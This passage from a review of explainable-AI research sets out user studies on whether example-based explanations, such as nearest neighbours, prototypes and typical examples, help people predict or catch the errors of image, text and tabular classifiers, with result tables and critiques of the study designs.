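In one case, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn as a flagpole. Participants saw the photograph with two training images of barns and two of flagpoles, and had to say which label the classifier had chosen. The method gives each such set of examples a score, *f*. It calculates how probable the photograph's embedding is given the two flagpoles, then divides this by the sum of that figure and the corresponding figure for the barns. If the embedding is six times as probable given the flagpoles as given the barns, *f* is 6/7, or 86%. Yang and colleagues called a set helpful if *f* was above 80%. For comparison, they also used sets with values of *f* spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so about half of these pointed to the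 label the classifier had not chosen.

The results come from 631 people recruited online, each of whom judged 150 images. The classifier, a version of the standard image network ResNet-50, had labeled 50 of the images correctly and 100 incorrectly. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classification. The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw both helpful examples and saliency maps. The first row is for an imaginary person who always knows the true label and assumes the classifier is always correct.

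| | Outputs predicted when the classifier was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true label | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Helpful examples and saliency maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. Explanations made people more likely to expect a mistake. This raised their overall score because two-thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong. If the classifier had been right about 90% of the images, and people had responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the study, they would have predicted 80% of its outputs without an explanation and only 75% with one.

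Nor did the examples produce the gain. Comparing everyone who saw examples with everyone who didn't, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference, whether the classifier was right or wrong. The saliency maps improved predictions of its mistakes and worsened predictions of its correct answers. (They don't always help, however. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found such maps of little use to real users in complex cases, though good enough for spotting biases in simple ones.)

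When the classifier was right, helpful sets of examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with the mixed sets, but they made no significant difference when it was wrong. Examples seemed to help most when the classifier was right and the categories were unfamiliar, as two breeds of terrier would be to someone who knows little about dogs. This makes sense because such a person can learn from the examples what the two breeds look like. But they are then learning the task itself, and they predict the classifier correctly because it happens to be right.

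There are two more reasons to be cautious about the effect of helpful sets. The mixed sets included many misleading ones, so some of the difference may come from bad examples doing harm. Yang and colleagues also chose each helpful set using the label that participants had to guess, and a set that steers people towards the answer for one image may not teach them anything about the next. However, the helpful sets failed to steer people when the classifier was wrong. Four images could lead the simulated learner to conclude that a barn was a flagpole, but people could see that it was a barn.

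Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tested the method with one medical student and seven radiology residents. The network classified chest X-rays by whether they showed a collapsed lung. Each explanation contained four training X-rays: a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. On average, participants correctly predicted the network's answer in six of eight cases. The network was wrong in half of the cases, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the network was always right would have scored four.

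However, participants also saw a map of the new X-ray before they made their prediction. It showed the network's probability of a collapsed lung at each pixel, and the network's answer was calculated from those probabilities. Participants could have predicted well from the map alone, and this part of the experiment had no group without examples. In a later part, all participants said whether they would certify the network for similar images, once with maps alone and once with maps and examples. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Adding the examples made no reliable difference.

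### Networks built on prototypes

Prototype networks for images usually compare parts of images. ProtoPNet, for example, identifies birds by comparing regions of a new photograph with patches of training photographs, such as a wing or a beak. It scores the photograph's similarity to ten of these prototypes for each of 200 species, then predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of scores. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where each branch depends on whether the photograph contains something like a particular patch. Both networks use the same patches for every photograph, whereas the methods described earlier select supporting examples separately for each prediction.

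In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested both networks with 50 participants, recruited online, for each method and task. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct one. Kim and colleagues left out the species names and used birds because most people can't tell 200 species apart. For comparison, the table includes Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the new photograph and shows no examples.

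| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people accepted | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 53.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% |
| Correct species chosen from four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 71.2% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They found wrong predictions somewhat less convincing than correct ones when they saw ProtoPNet's explanations, but almost as convincing when they saw ProtoTree's. The people who struggled with ProtoTree may have done so because their ratings of how similar patches looked barely matched its scores (the correlation was only 0.06). This seems likelier than confusion about decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly.

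The figures in the last row come from photographs that the networks classified correctly, so choosing the correct species also meant choosing the network's prediction. Grad-CAM did best, but when its network was wrong, people chose the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run the test with misclassified photographs for the prototype networks.

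Removing the species names also doesn't fully hide the right answer, because the prototypes are photographs of the species. A participant could compare the new bird with the four sets of pictures and choose the best match. Some of ProtoPNet's 54.5% may therefore reflect people identifying birds without learning anything about the network.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the test for hiding the similarity scores that ProtoPNet adds up and for sorting the prototypes by class. Nobody can reproduce a weighted sum without the numbers, but if the test showed all of them, people could work out the prediction from them without looking at the pictures, and the test would measure their arithmetic.

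Another possible reason for the poor results is that the pictures misrepresent what the network uses. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested recent prototype networks in *Keeping Parts Honest*. These networks were built on vision transformers, which mix information between all regions of an image. When the researchers covered a highlighted part of a bird with a plain colour, the networks still assigned that part 66% to 86% of its original evidence. That evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photograph. Someone who saw two matching beaks would expect the prediction to depend on the beak, and would get a counterfactual question about it wrong.

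Tomczyk and colleagues built a network that processes each part separately, so that this can't happen. With the same part covered, the share of evidence fell to 6%. They then ran a pilot study, adapted from HIVE, in which 33 people predicted the network's choice of species. Participants were right 51.5% of the time with the new network, 46.5% with an earlier prototype network called ProtoViT, 38.4% with Grad-CAM and 33.3% with another network based on parts. Each percentage comes from only about 99 answers, so the new network's lead over ProtoViT is five answers. The only significant difference Tomczyk and colleagues report is between the new network and the lowest-scoring one.

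*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used prototypes to explain a program that drives a car in a simple racing game. Two groups of 25 people, one with prototypes and one without, judged 20 scenes. In ten, the program drove safely on ordinary tracks, and in the other ten it failed on tracks with new road types and red obstacles. The prototypes helped people anticipate the failures but didn't raise their overall confidence. People could have done this just by expecting trouble whenever a scene looked unlike any of the prototypes. That strategy is useful, but it would not help them predict mistakes on familiar roads.

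Such experiments are still rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the explanations on people.

### Predicting the model and making decisions

Even a clear result on predicting a model might not carry over to decisions made with its help. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in experiments on the fat content of meals, using nearly the same explanations for both purposes. A simulated AI answered a question about each photograph of a meal, such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals with known fat content. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which Buçinca and colleagues regard as giving the user general rules to apply.

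In the prediction experiment, 183 people guessed the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation used examples or ingredients. When the explanation contained a mistake, they were right 40% of the time with examples and 41% with ingredients. These results give a developer no reason to choose one kind of explanation over the other.

The scores are also surprisingly low. Buçinca and colleagues told participants the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the model would give the true answer would have scored 75%. Participants evidently paid attention to the explanations, which made their predictions less accurate than this strategy would have been.

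In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then answered the question themselves. The two kinds of explanation now had different effects:

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The difference when the AI was right could easily be due to chance, but the 15-point difference when it was wrong is significant (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and obtained the same main results. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The four similar meals were plates of fries, which made the mistake easy to notice. A wrong list of ingredients should also reveal a mistake, but people have to read it and compare it with the photograph.

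People's preferences also differed between the experiments. When predicting what the AI would do, 62% preferred to work with the AI that showed examples, but when making decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they gave more wrong answers with it when the AI made a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference, because people making decisions can skip the explanation and may be more likely to do so when it takes more thought.

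A small follow-up study supports this idea. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as in the prediction experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study of incomes and biographies also thought aloud, so people working silently might gain less from examples than they did.

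## Whether examples help people catch wrong image classifications

People who know nothing about a model can still compare two photographs, so supporting examples should help them most with images. Most studies test this by showing people a photograph with a classifier's label and asking whether the label is right. Explanations that lead people to reject more wrong labels often lead them to reject more right ones too. In most of these studies at least half of the labels are wrong, far more than in ordinary use, so someone who accepts every label scores 50% or less.

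### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 people online and asked each to judge whether 30 image labels were correct. About half judged labels from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include many everyday objects, and the rest judged labels for 120 dog breeds. The classifier was ResNet-34, which is right about 73% of the time on ImageNet. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence. One group saw nothing more, three groups also saw a heatmap, and one group also saw the three training photographs nearest to the one being judged, all from the predicted category. Each group had at least 30 people.

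| Shown with the label and confidence | Objects: right labels accepted | Objects: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Three nearest photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |
| Heatmap: Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Heatmap: pixels that best preserve the label | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
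| Heatmap: the most prominent object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |

Seeing the nearest photographs helped people judge both right and wrong labels a little better when the images showed everyday objects. When the images showed dogs, the photographs made people more willing to accept any label, and they caught only a third of the wrong ones.

The last row shows why a high score on wrong labels can mislead. Its heatmap marks the most prominent object in the photograph without using the classifier, yet the people who saw it caught the most wrong dog labels. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* attributes this to the heatmaps' poor quality, which made people reject more labels in general.

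The table covers only ordinary photographs, but participants also judged photographs that the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Across all the photographs, people shown neighbours were right 76.1% of the time for objects, against 72.4% for people shown only the confidence score. For dogs, people shown neighbours did worse, at 57.2% against 61.7%, and this difference was statistically significant. For objects, Nguyen and colleagues report significant differences only between the neighbours and two of the heatmaps.

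In one case, the classifier labelled an altered photograph of a bee eater as a lorikeet. The three nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. In another case, it labelled an Eskimo dog as a malamute. The two breeds look much alike, so three photographs of malamutes only made the label more convincing.

Before each question, everyone in this experiment saw a short definition of the predicted category and three training photographs of it, which the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence. Nobody judged labels without examples, so the experiment measured the effect of adding three close matches to three clear examples. For dogs, people caught more mistakes without the close matches.

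Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for ordinary photographs to reflect how often the classifier is right in practice. After this reweighting, people with neighbours judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly, more than any other group. They did slightly better than a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is at least 50%, which was right 81.1% of the time. This is consistent with the table because most labels are right in practice, and neighbours led people to accept more of the correct ones. Whether neighbours are a good choice for dogs depends on how harmful it is to miss a mistake.

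When the classifier's confidence was close to 50%, people with neighbours did slightly worse on objects than people without (71.1% against 73.6%). Some of the apparent errors were due to the official labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 63% of the photographs that people with neighbours had judged wrongly had a debatable label. For example, one photograph and its neighbours all showed a large spider, but the photograph's official label was "spider web".

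Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, asked 501 people to decide whether to trust an AI's classifications of wild mushrooms, a task where a missed mistake could be fatal. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation: nearest neighbours, Grad-CAM heatmaps, or visual concepts that parts of the network respond to. Neighbours improved decisions the most on average, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. The average is a poor guide to safety here, because neighbours could help with nine species and still make a poisonous tenth look edible.

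### Why close matches can hide a mistake

Choosing the nearest photographs from the predicted category makes the prediction look more plausible, whether or not it is right. If the training set contains 100 malamutes, some will look more like Eskimo dogs than others, and a person will see those when the classifier mistakes an Eskimo dog for a malamute. A larger training set is more likely to contain a close lookalike. The bee eater was an easier case because no lorikeet looks much like one.

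Related bird species pose the same problem as dog breeds. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested whether marking the matching parts of the photographs helps. They ran the test on 200 bird species and separately on ImageNet, each with six groups of about 60 people. Everyone saw the label and a confidence score. People judging birds also saw six photographs of the predicted species before each bird.

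Here the classifier predicted a species by taking a vote among the new photograph's nearest neighbours in the training set. The plain version used the 20 nearest. The patch-matching version started with the 50 nearest, reranked them by how well their five best-matching patches corresponded to patches in the new photograph, and used the top 20. With both versions, people saw at most five neighbours, all from the winning species. They did not see any neighbours from other species, although the confidence score was the winner's share of all 20 votes.

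These are the results for birds. The figures marked "about" follow from the overall accuracy and the share of labels that people accepted.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Plain nearest neighbours | about 96% | 33.2% |
| Patch-matching neighbours, patches not marked | about 93% | about 39% |
| Patch-matching neighbours, patches marked | 86.0% | 53.5% |

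Plain neighbours again made people more likely to accept labels, whether right or wrong. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they share the same classifier and the same way of choosing neighbours. When the patches were marked, the share of wrong labels that people rejected rose by about 15 percentage points, while the share of right labels they rejected rose by about 7, so the marks helped people tell wrong labels from right ones. A second patch-matching method also helped, but by less.

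In one case, both classifiers labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the marked patches rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such results arose because the patch-matching neighbours were more varied and because some of the marked patches contained only background, which may have made people doubt the classifier. In Kenny and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the boxes made wrong labels for a few ambiguous photographs seem slightly more correct. Whether a box makes a match look better or worse evidently depends on what is inside it.

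The ImageNet results contradict those from 2021. People with no explanation did best, at 81.6%. Those shown plain neighbours scored 75.8%, and those shown marked patches scored 77.2% or 78.9%, depending on the method. But the group with no explanation worked with an ordinary network, which made different mistakes on different photographs and calculated its confidence differently. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the choice of photographs and predictions could have affected the scores. So it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the explanations. The same problem affects comparisons with the first row of the bird table.

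The study also estimated accuracy if the classifier decided the cases it was most confident about and people judged only the rest. For ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6% with no explanation, and from 85.4% to 87.9% with patches marked by the method that did better on birds. This is complementary performance, but most of the gain seems to come from dividing the work, since people did just as well without examples. For birds, the largest gain was under one percentage point, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 86.7% with plain neighbours.

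### Showing the other possibilities

A display could instead include the labels that the classifier nearly chose. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PCNN* with bird photographs and 60 volunteers from their own institution. Each volunteer judged about 30 labels, drawn from equal numbers of right and wrong ones, using five training photographs for each label. For 33 people, all five showed the predicted species. The other 27 saw the nearest photograph from each of the classifier's five most probable species.

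| Photographs shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People who saw examples from only the predicted species accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong labels. When the classifier mislabelled a bird as a Caspian tern, for instance, five example images of Caspian terns looked like good evidence for the label. The other display included examples from several species, which showed that they fitted the photograph about as well.

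The wider display usually includes the right answer too. The bird classifier that Nguyen and colleagues started from ranked the true species first 85.9% of the time and among its top five 97.5% of the time. So in about 82% of its mistakes, the true species was among its next four guesses. A person can notice that the true species' photograph matches better without already knowing that species.

Showing five species also made people more suspicious of correct labels, which are far more common than wrong ones in ordinary use. Suppose people responded the same way to 1,000 labels from the study's system, which was right 88.6% of the time. With five species instead of one, they would catch about 31 more mistakes but reject about 99 more correct labels. Their overall accuracy would be 76% instead of 83%, and they would do better than either by accepting every label, which would give 88.6%. Showing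 five species would be worthwhile only where missing a mistake does much more harm than rechecking a correct label.

The experiment had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether either display is better than showing no examples. Its main result is that five photographs of the predicted species are a poor way to check a label.

The same kind of comparison helped a computer more than it helped the volunteers. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species. It compared each new photograph with the nearest training photograph from each of the ten species the classifier rated most probable. Multiplying its scores by the classifier's probabilities raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The volunteers judged labels from this combined system, which may already have corrected some of the easiest mistakes to spot.

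Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, also showed examples from neighbouring classes, and did include a condition without examples. (A different Yang tested Bayesian teaching.) Their 33 participants, all staff at a US research laboratory, decided whether to follow a classifier's labels for ten species of leaf. The classifier was 71% accurate in general and right for 20 of the 27 leaves in each round.

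The display started from the new leaf and followed chains of similar training leaves. The chains began with leaves of the predicted species, some of them increasingly like another species, and ended with leaves of that other species. Each participant completed eight rounds, one for each combination of four displays (a grid, a tree, a network and no examples) and two ways of showing a leaf (a picture or a chart of 14 measurements such as elongation).

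People made better decisions with every display than with no examples, and they were less likely to follow wrong labels. With pictures, they were also somewhat less likely to reject correct labels. The arrangement of the pictures made little difference to decisions, although people found the grid slightly more helpful. With charts, the tree and the network worked better than the grid, perhaps because people needed more guidance about which leaves to compare.

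Whether people saw pictures or charts mattered far more. Averaged over participants, pictures led to better decisions than charts by 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large. This fairly directly supports Boström's idea that people can reason about the objects themselves. But some of the advantage must come from seeing the new leaf as a picture, because the rounds without examples also used either pictures or charts.

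These conditions were favourable because participants found out after each decision whether the classifier had been right, which gave them many chances to learn the species and the classifier's weaknesses. Someone identifying a leaf on a walk usually gets no such feedback.

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared how two kinds of examples affected 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise people's sketches. When the program failed to recognise a sketch, users who saw training sketches of what they had meant to draw felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Training sketches from similar classes didn't always improve users' opinion of the program, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations.

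The QuickDraw users didn't need help catching mistakes, because they knew what they had drawn. But a company that chose its display by asking users what they thought of the program could end up choosing the display that best hides the program's weaknesses. In the bird experiment, people using that kind of display would have missed more than half of the mistakes they could have caught.

### Typical examples of an unfamiliar script

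Showing examples from several classes gives people more to compare. A simpler change is to show only the predicted class, using typical examples instead of close matches to the image being classified. Ford and Keane (2025) tried this in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, using handwritten numerals in Kannada, a southern Indian script that most English speakers can't read.

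Kenny, Ford and colleagues continued Keane and Kenny's work on twin systems with a 2021 study using the handwritten digits of MNIST. They tested the effects of explaining classifications by example and of the classifier's error rate. Ford and Keane describe the approach as promising for familiar material like this, but in their 2023 study, people without expertise had trouble using such examples in a less familiar domain. This would make sense if people mostly judge digits by reading them, because someone who can't read the script has to rely on the examples.

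Feature-guided neighbour selection chooses the examples as follows:

1. Take 1,000 training images of a numeral and use LIME to find the patches of each image that most affected the network's classification.
2. Combine patches that recur across the images, and keep those that have a large effect on the network's confidence for that numeral in general. Remove near-duplicates, leaving up to seven.
3. Build a prototype of the numeral by taking the median value of each pixel over all its training images.
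4. Rank the training images of the predicted numeral by how little they differ from the prototype inside the chosen patches, and show the best three.

For a training image *N* and a prototype *P*, the score in step 4 is

‖*M*₁(*N* − *P*)‖² + ‖*M*₂(*N* − *P*)‖² + … + ‖*M*₇(*N* − *P*)‖²

where each *M* keeps the pixels in one patch and sets the rest to zero. A low score means that the image is typical in the places that matter to the network.

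This formula uses only the new image's predicted label, not the image itself. Unless the program first makes a shortlist of close matches, two quite different images with the same predicted label will get the same three examples. These examples are therefore more like typical members of the class than neighbours of the new image. Ford and Keane found that they were farther from the new image than ordinary neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

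Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers. Participants first saw examples of the numerals, then judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong, each shown with three training images of the predicted numeral. One group saw feature-guided examples and the other saw the neighbours chosen by COLE, the earlier twin-system method.

| | Feature-guided examples | Ordinary neighbours |
|---|---|---|
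| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5, higher means more correct) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Share of correct judgments | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Share of incorrect judgments | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Time per item | 12.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |

The typical examples made wrong labels look more clearly wrong and barely changed the ratings of right labels. This is better than the usual pattern, where people catch more mistakes only by doubting every label more. The improvement was modest, and people didn't notice it. The two groups rated the examples similarly helpful and didn't differ significantly in their trust in the system or their satisfaction with it. Both groups found the examples less helpful when the label was wrong.

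Every group in the study saw an explanation, so the study shows that typical examples work better than close matches here, but not that they work better than the label alone. If close matches make mistakes harder to see, as they did with dog breeds, typical examples may have done better partly because they avoid that harm. A printed chart of the numerals might have worked as well as typical examples, and would have been much simpler to produce.

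The method would be harder to apply to photographs. The Kannada numerals are clean and centred, so the median of thousands of images still looks like a numeral. The median of thousands of photographs of malamutes, taken from different angles against different backgrounds, would be a blur. Clear examples like those every group saw in the 2021 dog experiment are probably more practical than a median image. In that experiment too, people who were not also shown close matches caught more mistakes.

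### What expertise changes

Already knowing the predicted category doesn't seem to help much. In the 2021 study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, participants said before each question whether they knew it. With neighbours, they judged 76.5% of labels correctly for objects they knew and 74.3% for objects they didn't. For dogs, the figures were 56.4% for known breeds and 57.8% for unknown ones. People can apparently recognise a malamute without knowing how it differs from an Eskimo dog.

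Expertise in machine learning doesn't seem to help much either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and researchers in the field. The six who saw neighbours scored 76.7%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary participants. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 68.0%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary participants. In Yang and colleagues' leaf study, 16 of the 33 participants had a background in data analysis or machine learning, which made no clear difference to the quality of their decisions.

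Expertise in the subject itself should matter more. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imperfections of XAI* with 136 people, recruited mainly through groups interested in birds and conservation and through an online platform. They used a short identification quiz to separate 83 experts, who averaged 84%, from 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. 42 experts and 25 non-experts saw example-based explanations, and the others read a verbal description of the features that supposedly identified the bird.

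Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. Those who saw examples got the three most similar training photographs, whatever their species. In half of the cases, all three belonged to the species the AI had named, and in the other half, at least two did not. The AI was right in half of the cases of each type.

Some experts identified a bird correctly and then received wrong advice. They kept their own answer 57% of the time when the three photographs were not all of the predicted species, but only 29% of the time when all three were (p < 0.001). Matching photographs therefore made experts more likely to give up a right answer. The verbal descriptions had no comparable effect.

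Spitzer and colleagues call examples "incorrect" when they don't match the AI's answer, and say that correct examples deceived the experts. This wording can be confusing because the mismatched examples may accurately reflect the AI's measure of similarity. In one case, the AI labelled a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but the three most similar photographs were all Tennessee warblers. These examples were "incorrect" only because they contradicted a wrong prediction. A display restricted to the predicted species would have hidden the contradiction.

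When the AI was right, both experts and non-experts who had started with a wrong answer were also less likely to switch to the AI's answer if the examples didn't match it. For non-experts, the difference was 26 percentage points. Each kind of case used a different set of about ten photographs, so some of these differences may be due to the particular birds shown.

Spitzer and colleagues found no difference between matched and mismatched examples in helping non-experts resist wrong advice, but this is weak evidence because the non-experts rarely had a right answer to defend. The 25 who saw examples got only 25 of 300 bird identifications (8.3%) right on their own. Only some of those right answers would have come before wrong advice, far too few to compare the two kinds of example.

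Experts who saw examples improved from 45.8% to 55.4% accuracy, which was better than the AI's 50%. They achieved this complementary performance only because the researchers had selected the AI's answers so that half were wrong. The AI was right on 86% of all the test photographs from the bird families used in the study. Non-experts improved greatly, to 43.0%, but were still less accurate than the AI was on the selected answers.

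Participants saw the three photographs without species names. An expert could recognise the birds as Tennessee warblers and see that they contradicted the AI's answer, but a beginner would notice only that they looked rather like the new bird. Printing the species name under each photograph would have given the beginner the same warning.

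## Whether examples help with decisions about text and tables

A birdwatcher can compare a new bird with three photographs in a few seconds. Comparing a loan application with three earlier ones takes longer, because the user has to compare them field by field and guess how much each difference matters. For example, an applicant may earn more than a past borrower but have a shorter credit history. With text, users have to read every example before they can compare anything.

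Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *LEAFAGE*, where a classifier labelled houses in Iowa as high or low in value from five features, such as living area and overall quality. Each example-based explanation had two tables, one with the five most similar houses from the predicted class and one with the five most similar from the other class. With the house in question, that made 55 values to read.

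Adhikari and colleagues chose houses that were similar according to the classifier. They fitted a simple linear model to its behaviour near the new house *z*, which gave a list of feature weights *w*, and then scored each training house *t* by

|*w* · *t* − *w* · *z*| × ‖*t* − *z*‖

A low score means a close match. Suppose the classifier uses only living area. One training house differs from the new one by 1 unit in area and 0.1 in age, and another differs by 0.1 in area and 2 in age. The first is closer by ordinary distance, but it scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.2, so the user sees the second. This choice is sensible, but someone who doesn't know that the classifier ignores age may wonder why the program picked a house of such a different age.

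In a test of forward prediction, 86 people recruited online saw how the classifier labeled one house and then guessed how it would label a similar one. Their average scores, apparently out of ten, were 8.83 with examples, 8.40 with no explanation and 7.20 with a chart of feature importance. The examples were not significantly better than no explanation, and the chart was significantly worse. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy, because repeating the label of the first house would often have been right. Some participants complained about the amount of information in the tables.

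### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. As described earlier, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and the model 87.0%. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed three of the displays: two similar training reviews, a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the model, and a heatmap that highlighted words at random. The table gives the gain in accuracy over people who had the same information without the explanation.

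| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

The random heatmap gave no information about which words matter, yet it helped almost as much as the examples did. The most likely reason is that any explanation makes a prediction look better supported, so people follow it more often. This improves their accuracy when the model is much more accurate than they are. Suppose people are right 51% of the time when they decide alone and 87% of the time when they copy the model. Copying it in another 19% of cases would then add the 7 points. They would also follow more of its wrong predictions, and if the model were less accurate than they are, following it more often would make them less accurate.

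Another of Lai and Tan's findings fits this account. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* that telling people the model was highly accurate could improve their performance about as much as a feature-based explanation did. The random highlighting may also have made some people read more carefully. Either way, the 8-point gain is weak evidence that people learned anything from the two reviews. A fairer comparison would be with two training reviews picked at random.

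### What an ideal user could gain

Guo and colleagues' main aim was to measure how much an explanation could help, so that a disappointing result is easier to interpret. They imagine an ideal user who knows exactly how often each kind of review turns out to be fake, and who always makes the best decision on the information available. They define three values:

- The *theoretic value* is *R*(review) − *R*(nothing). Here *R* is the ideal user's expected score with the information in brackets, and "nothing" means giving the same answer every time.
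- The *human-complementary value* is *R*(review) − *R*(people's decisions), where the decisions are those people make without the explanation. It measures what people have so far failed to get out of the reviews.
- The *behavioural value* is people's actual score with the explanation minus their score without it, as in the table above.

Suppose half the reviews are fake, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, and the ideal user scores 90% by reading them. The theoretic value is then 40 points. If the ideal user could score 60% from people's decisions alone, the complementary value is 30 points. If people score 60% without the explanation and 68% with it, the behavioural value is 8 points.

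Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user gains nothing from an explanation computed from the input and the prediction. The same is true of supporting examples, even though their labels are real observations, because the ideal user already knows everything those labels show. Examples can therefore help only people who don't know what fake reviews are like or fail to apply what they know.

Guo and colleagues also compare explanations by calculating how well an ideal user would do with the explanation but without the review. For the fake reviews, this was 40% to 50% of the theoretic value for both the examples and the real heatmap. They estimate that good use of the examples could raise accuracy by roughly 10 points over the prediction alone, and good use of the heatmap by roughly 15. People actually gained 8 points with the examples and 10 with the heatmap.

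A gain close to the possible maximum doesn't show that people benefited from the information in the examples, because they gained 7 points even from random highlighting. The estimates of the maximum are also rough, because Guo and colleagues had to recreate the explanations from Lai and Tan's description, and they sorted reviews into clusters so that the ideal user could not memorise the answer to each one.

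The measures are more convincing as a way to choose a task before recruiting anyone. In Bansal and colleagues' study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, most of the feature-based explanations added almost no information to people's own decisions. As expected from this, accuracy changed by no more than two points. Guo and colleagues also compared explanations of a chest X-ray model. A nearest neighbour was more informative by itself than either of two feature-based explanations, but none of the three added much information to decisions derived from the written radiology reports.

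### Loans, reoffending and shares

Cau and Spano tested examples on tables with 288 people, few of whom knew much about lending. Each person decided whether to accept or reject loan applications described by eleven features. A random forest with an accuracy of 83% gave advice. There were six conditions, with about 48 people in each:

- no AI
- the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy
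- the same information with the three nearest past applications
- the same information with a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the prediction
- the same information with an if-then rule that nearly always leads to the prediction
- the same information with three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would reverse the prediction

Participants practised on eight applications and learned the right answer after each. They then decided eight more without feedback. The AI was right on five of those eight.

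Accuracy did not differ significantly between the six conditions. The feature chart and the counterfactuals came closest to a significant improvement (p = 0.035 and 0.015), but Cau and Spano had set a threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. The past applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, on how often people agreed with the AI, or on how hard they found the task. With only 48 people making eight decisions each, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

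The AI's confidence mattered much more. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4. But confidence was a bad guide to accuracy in this study, because the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases and in three of the four low-confidence ones. People tended to follow wrong advice when the AI's confidence was high and reject correct advice when it was low, and showing them past applications did not correct this.

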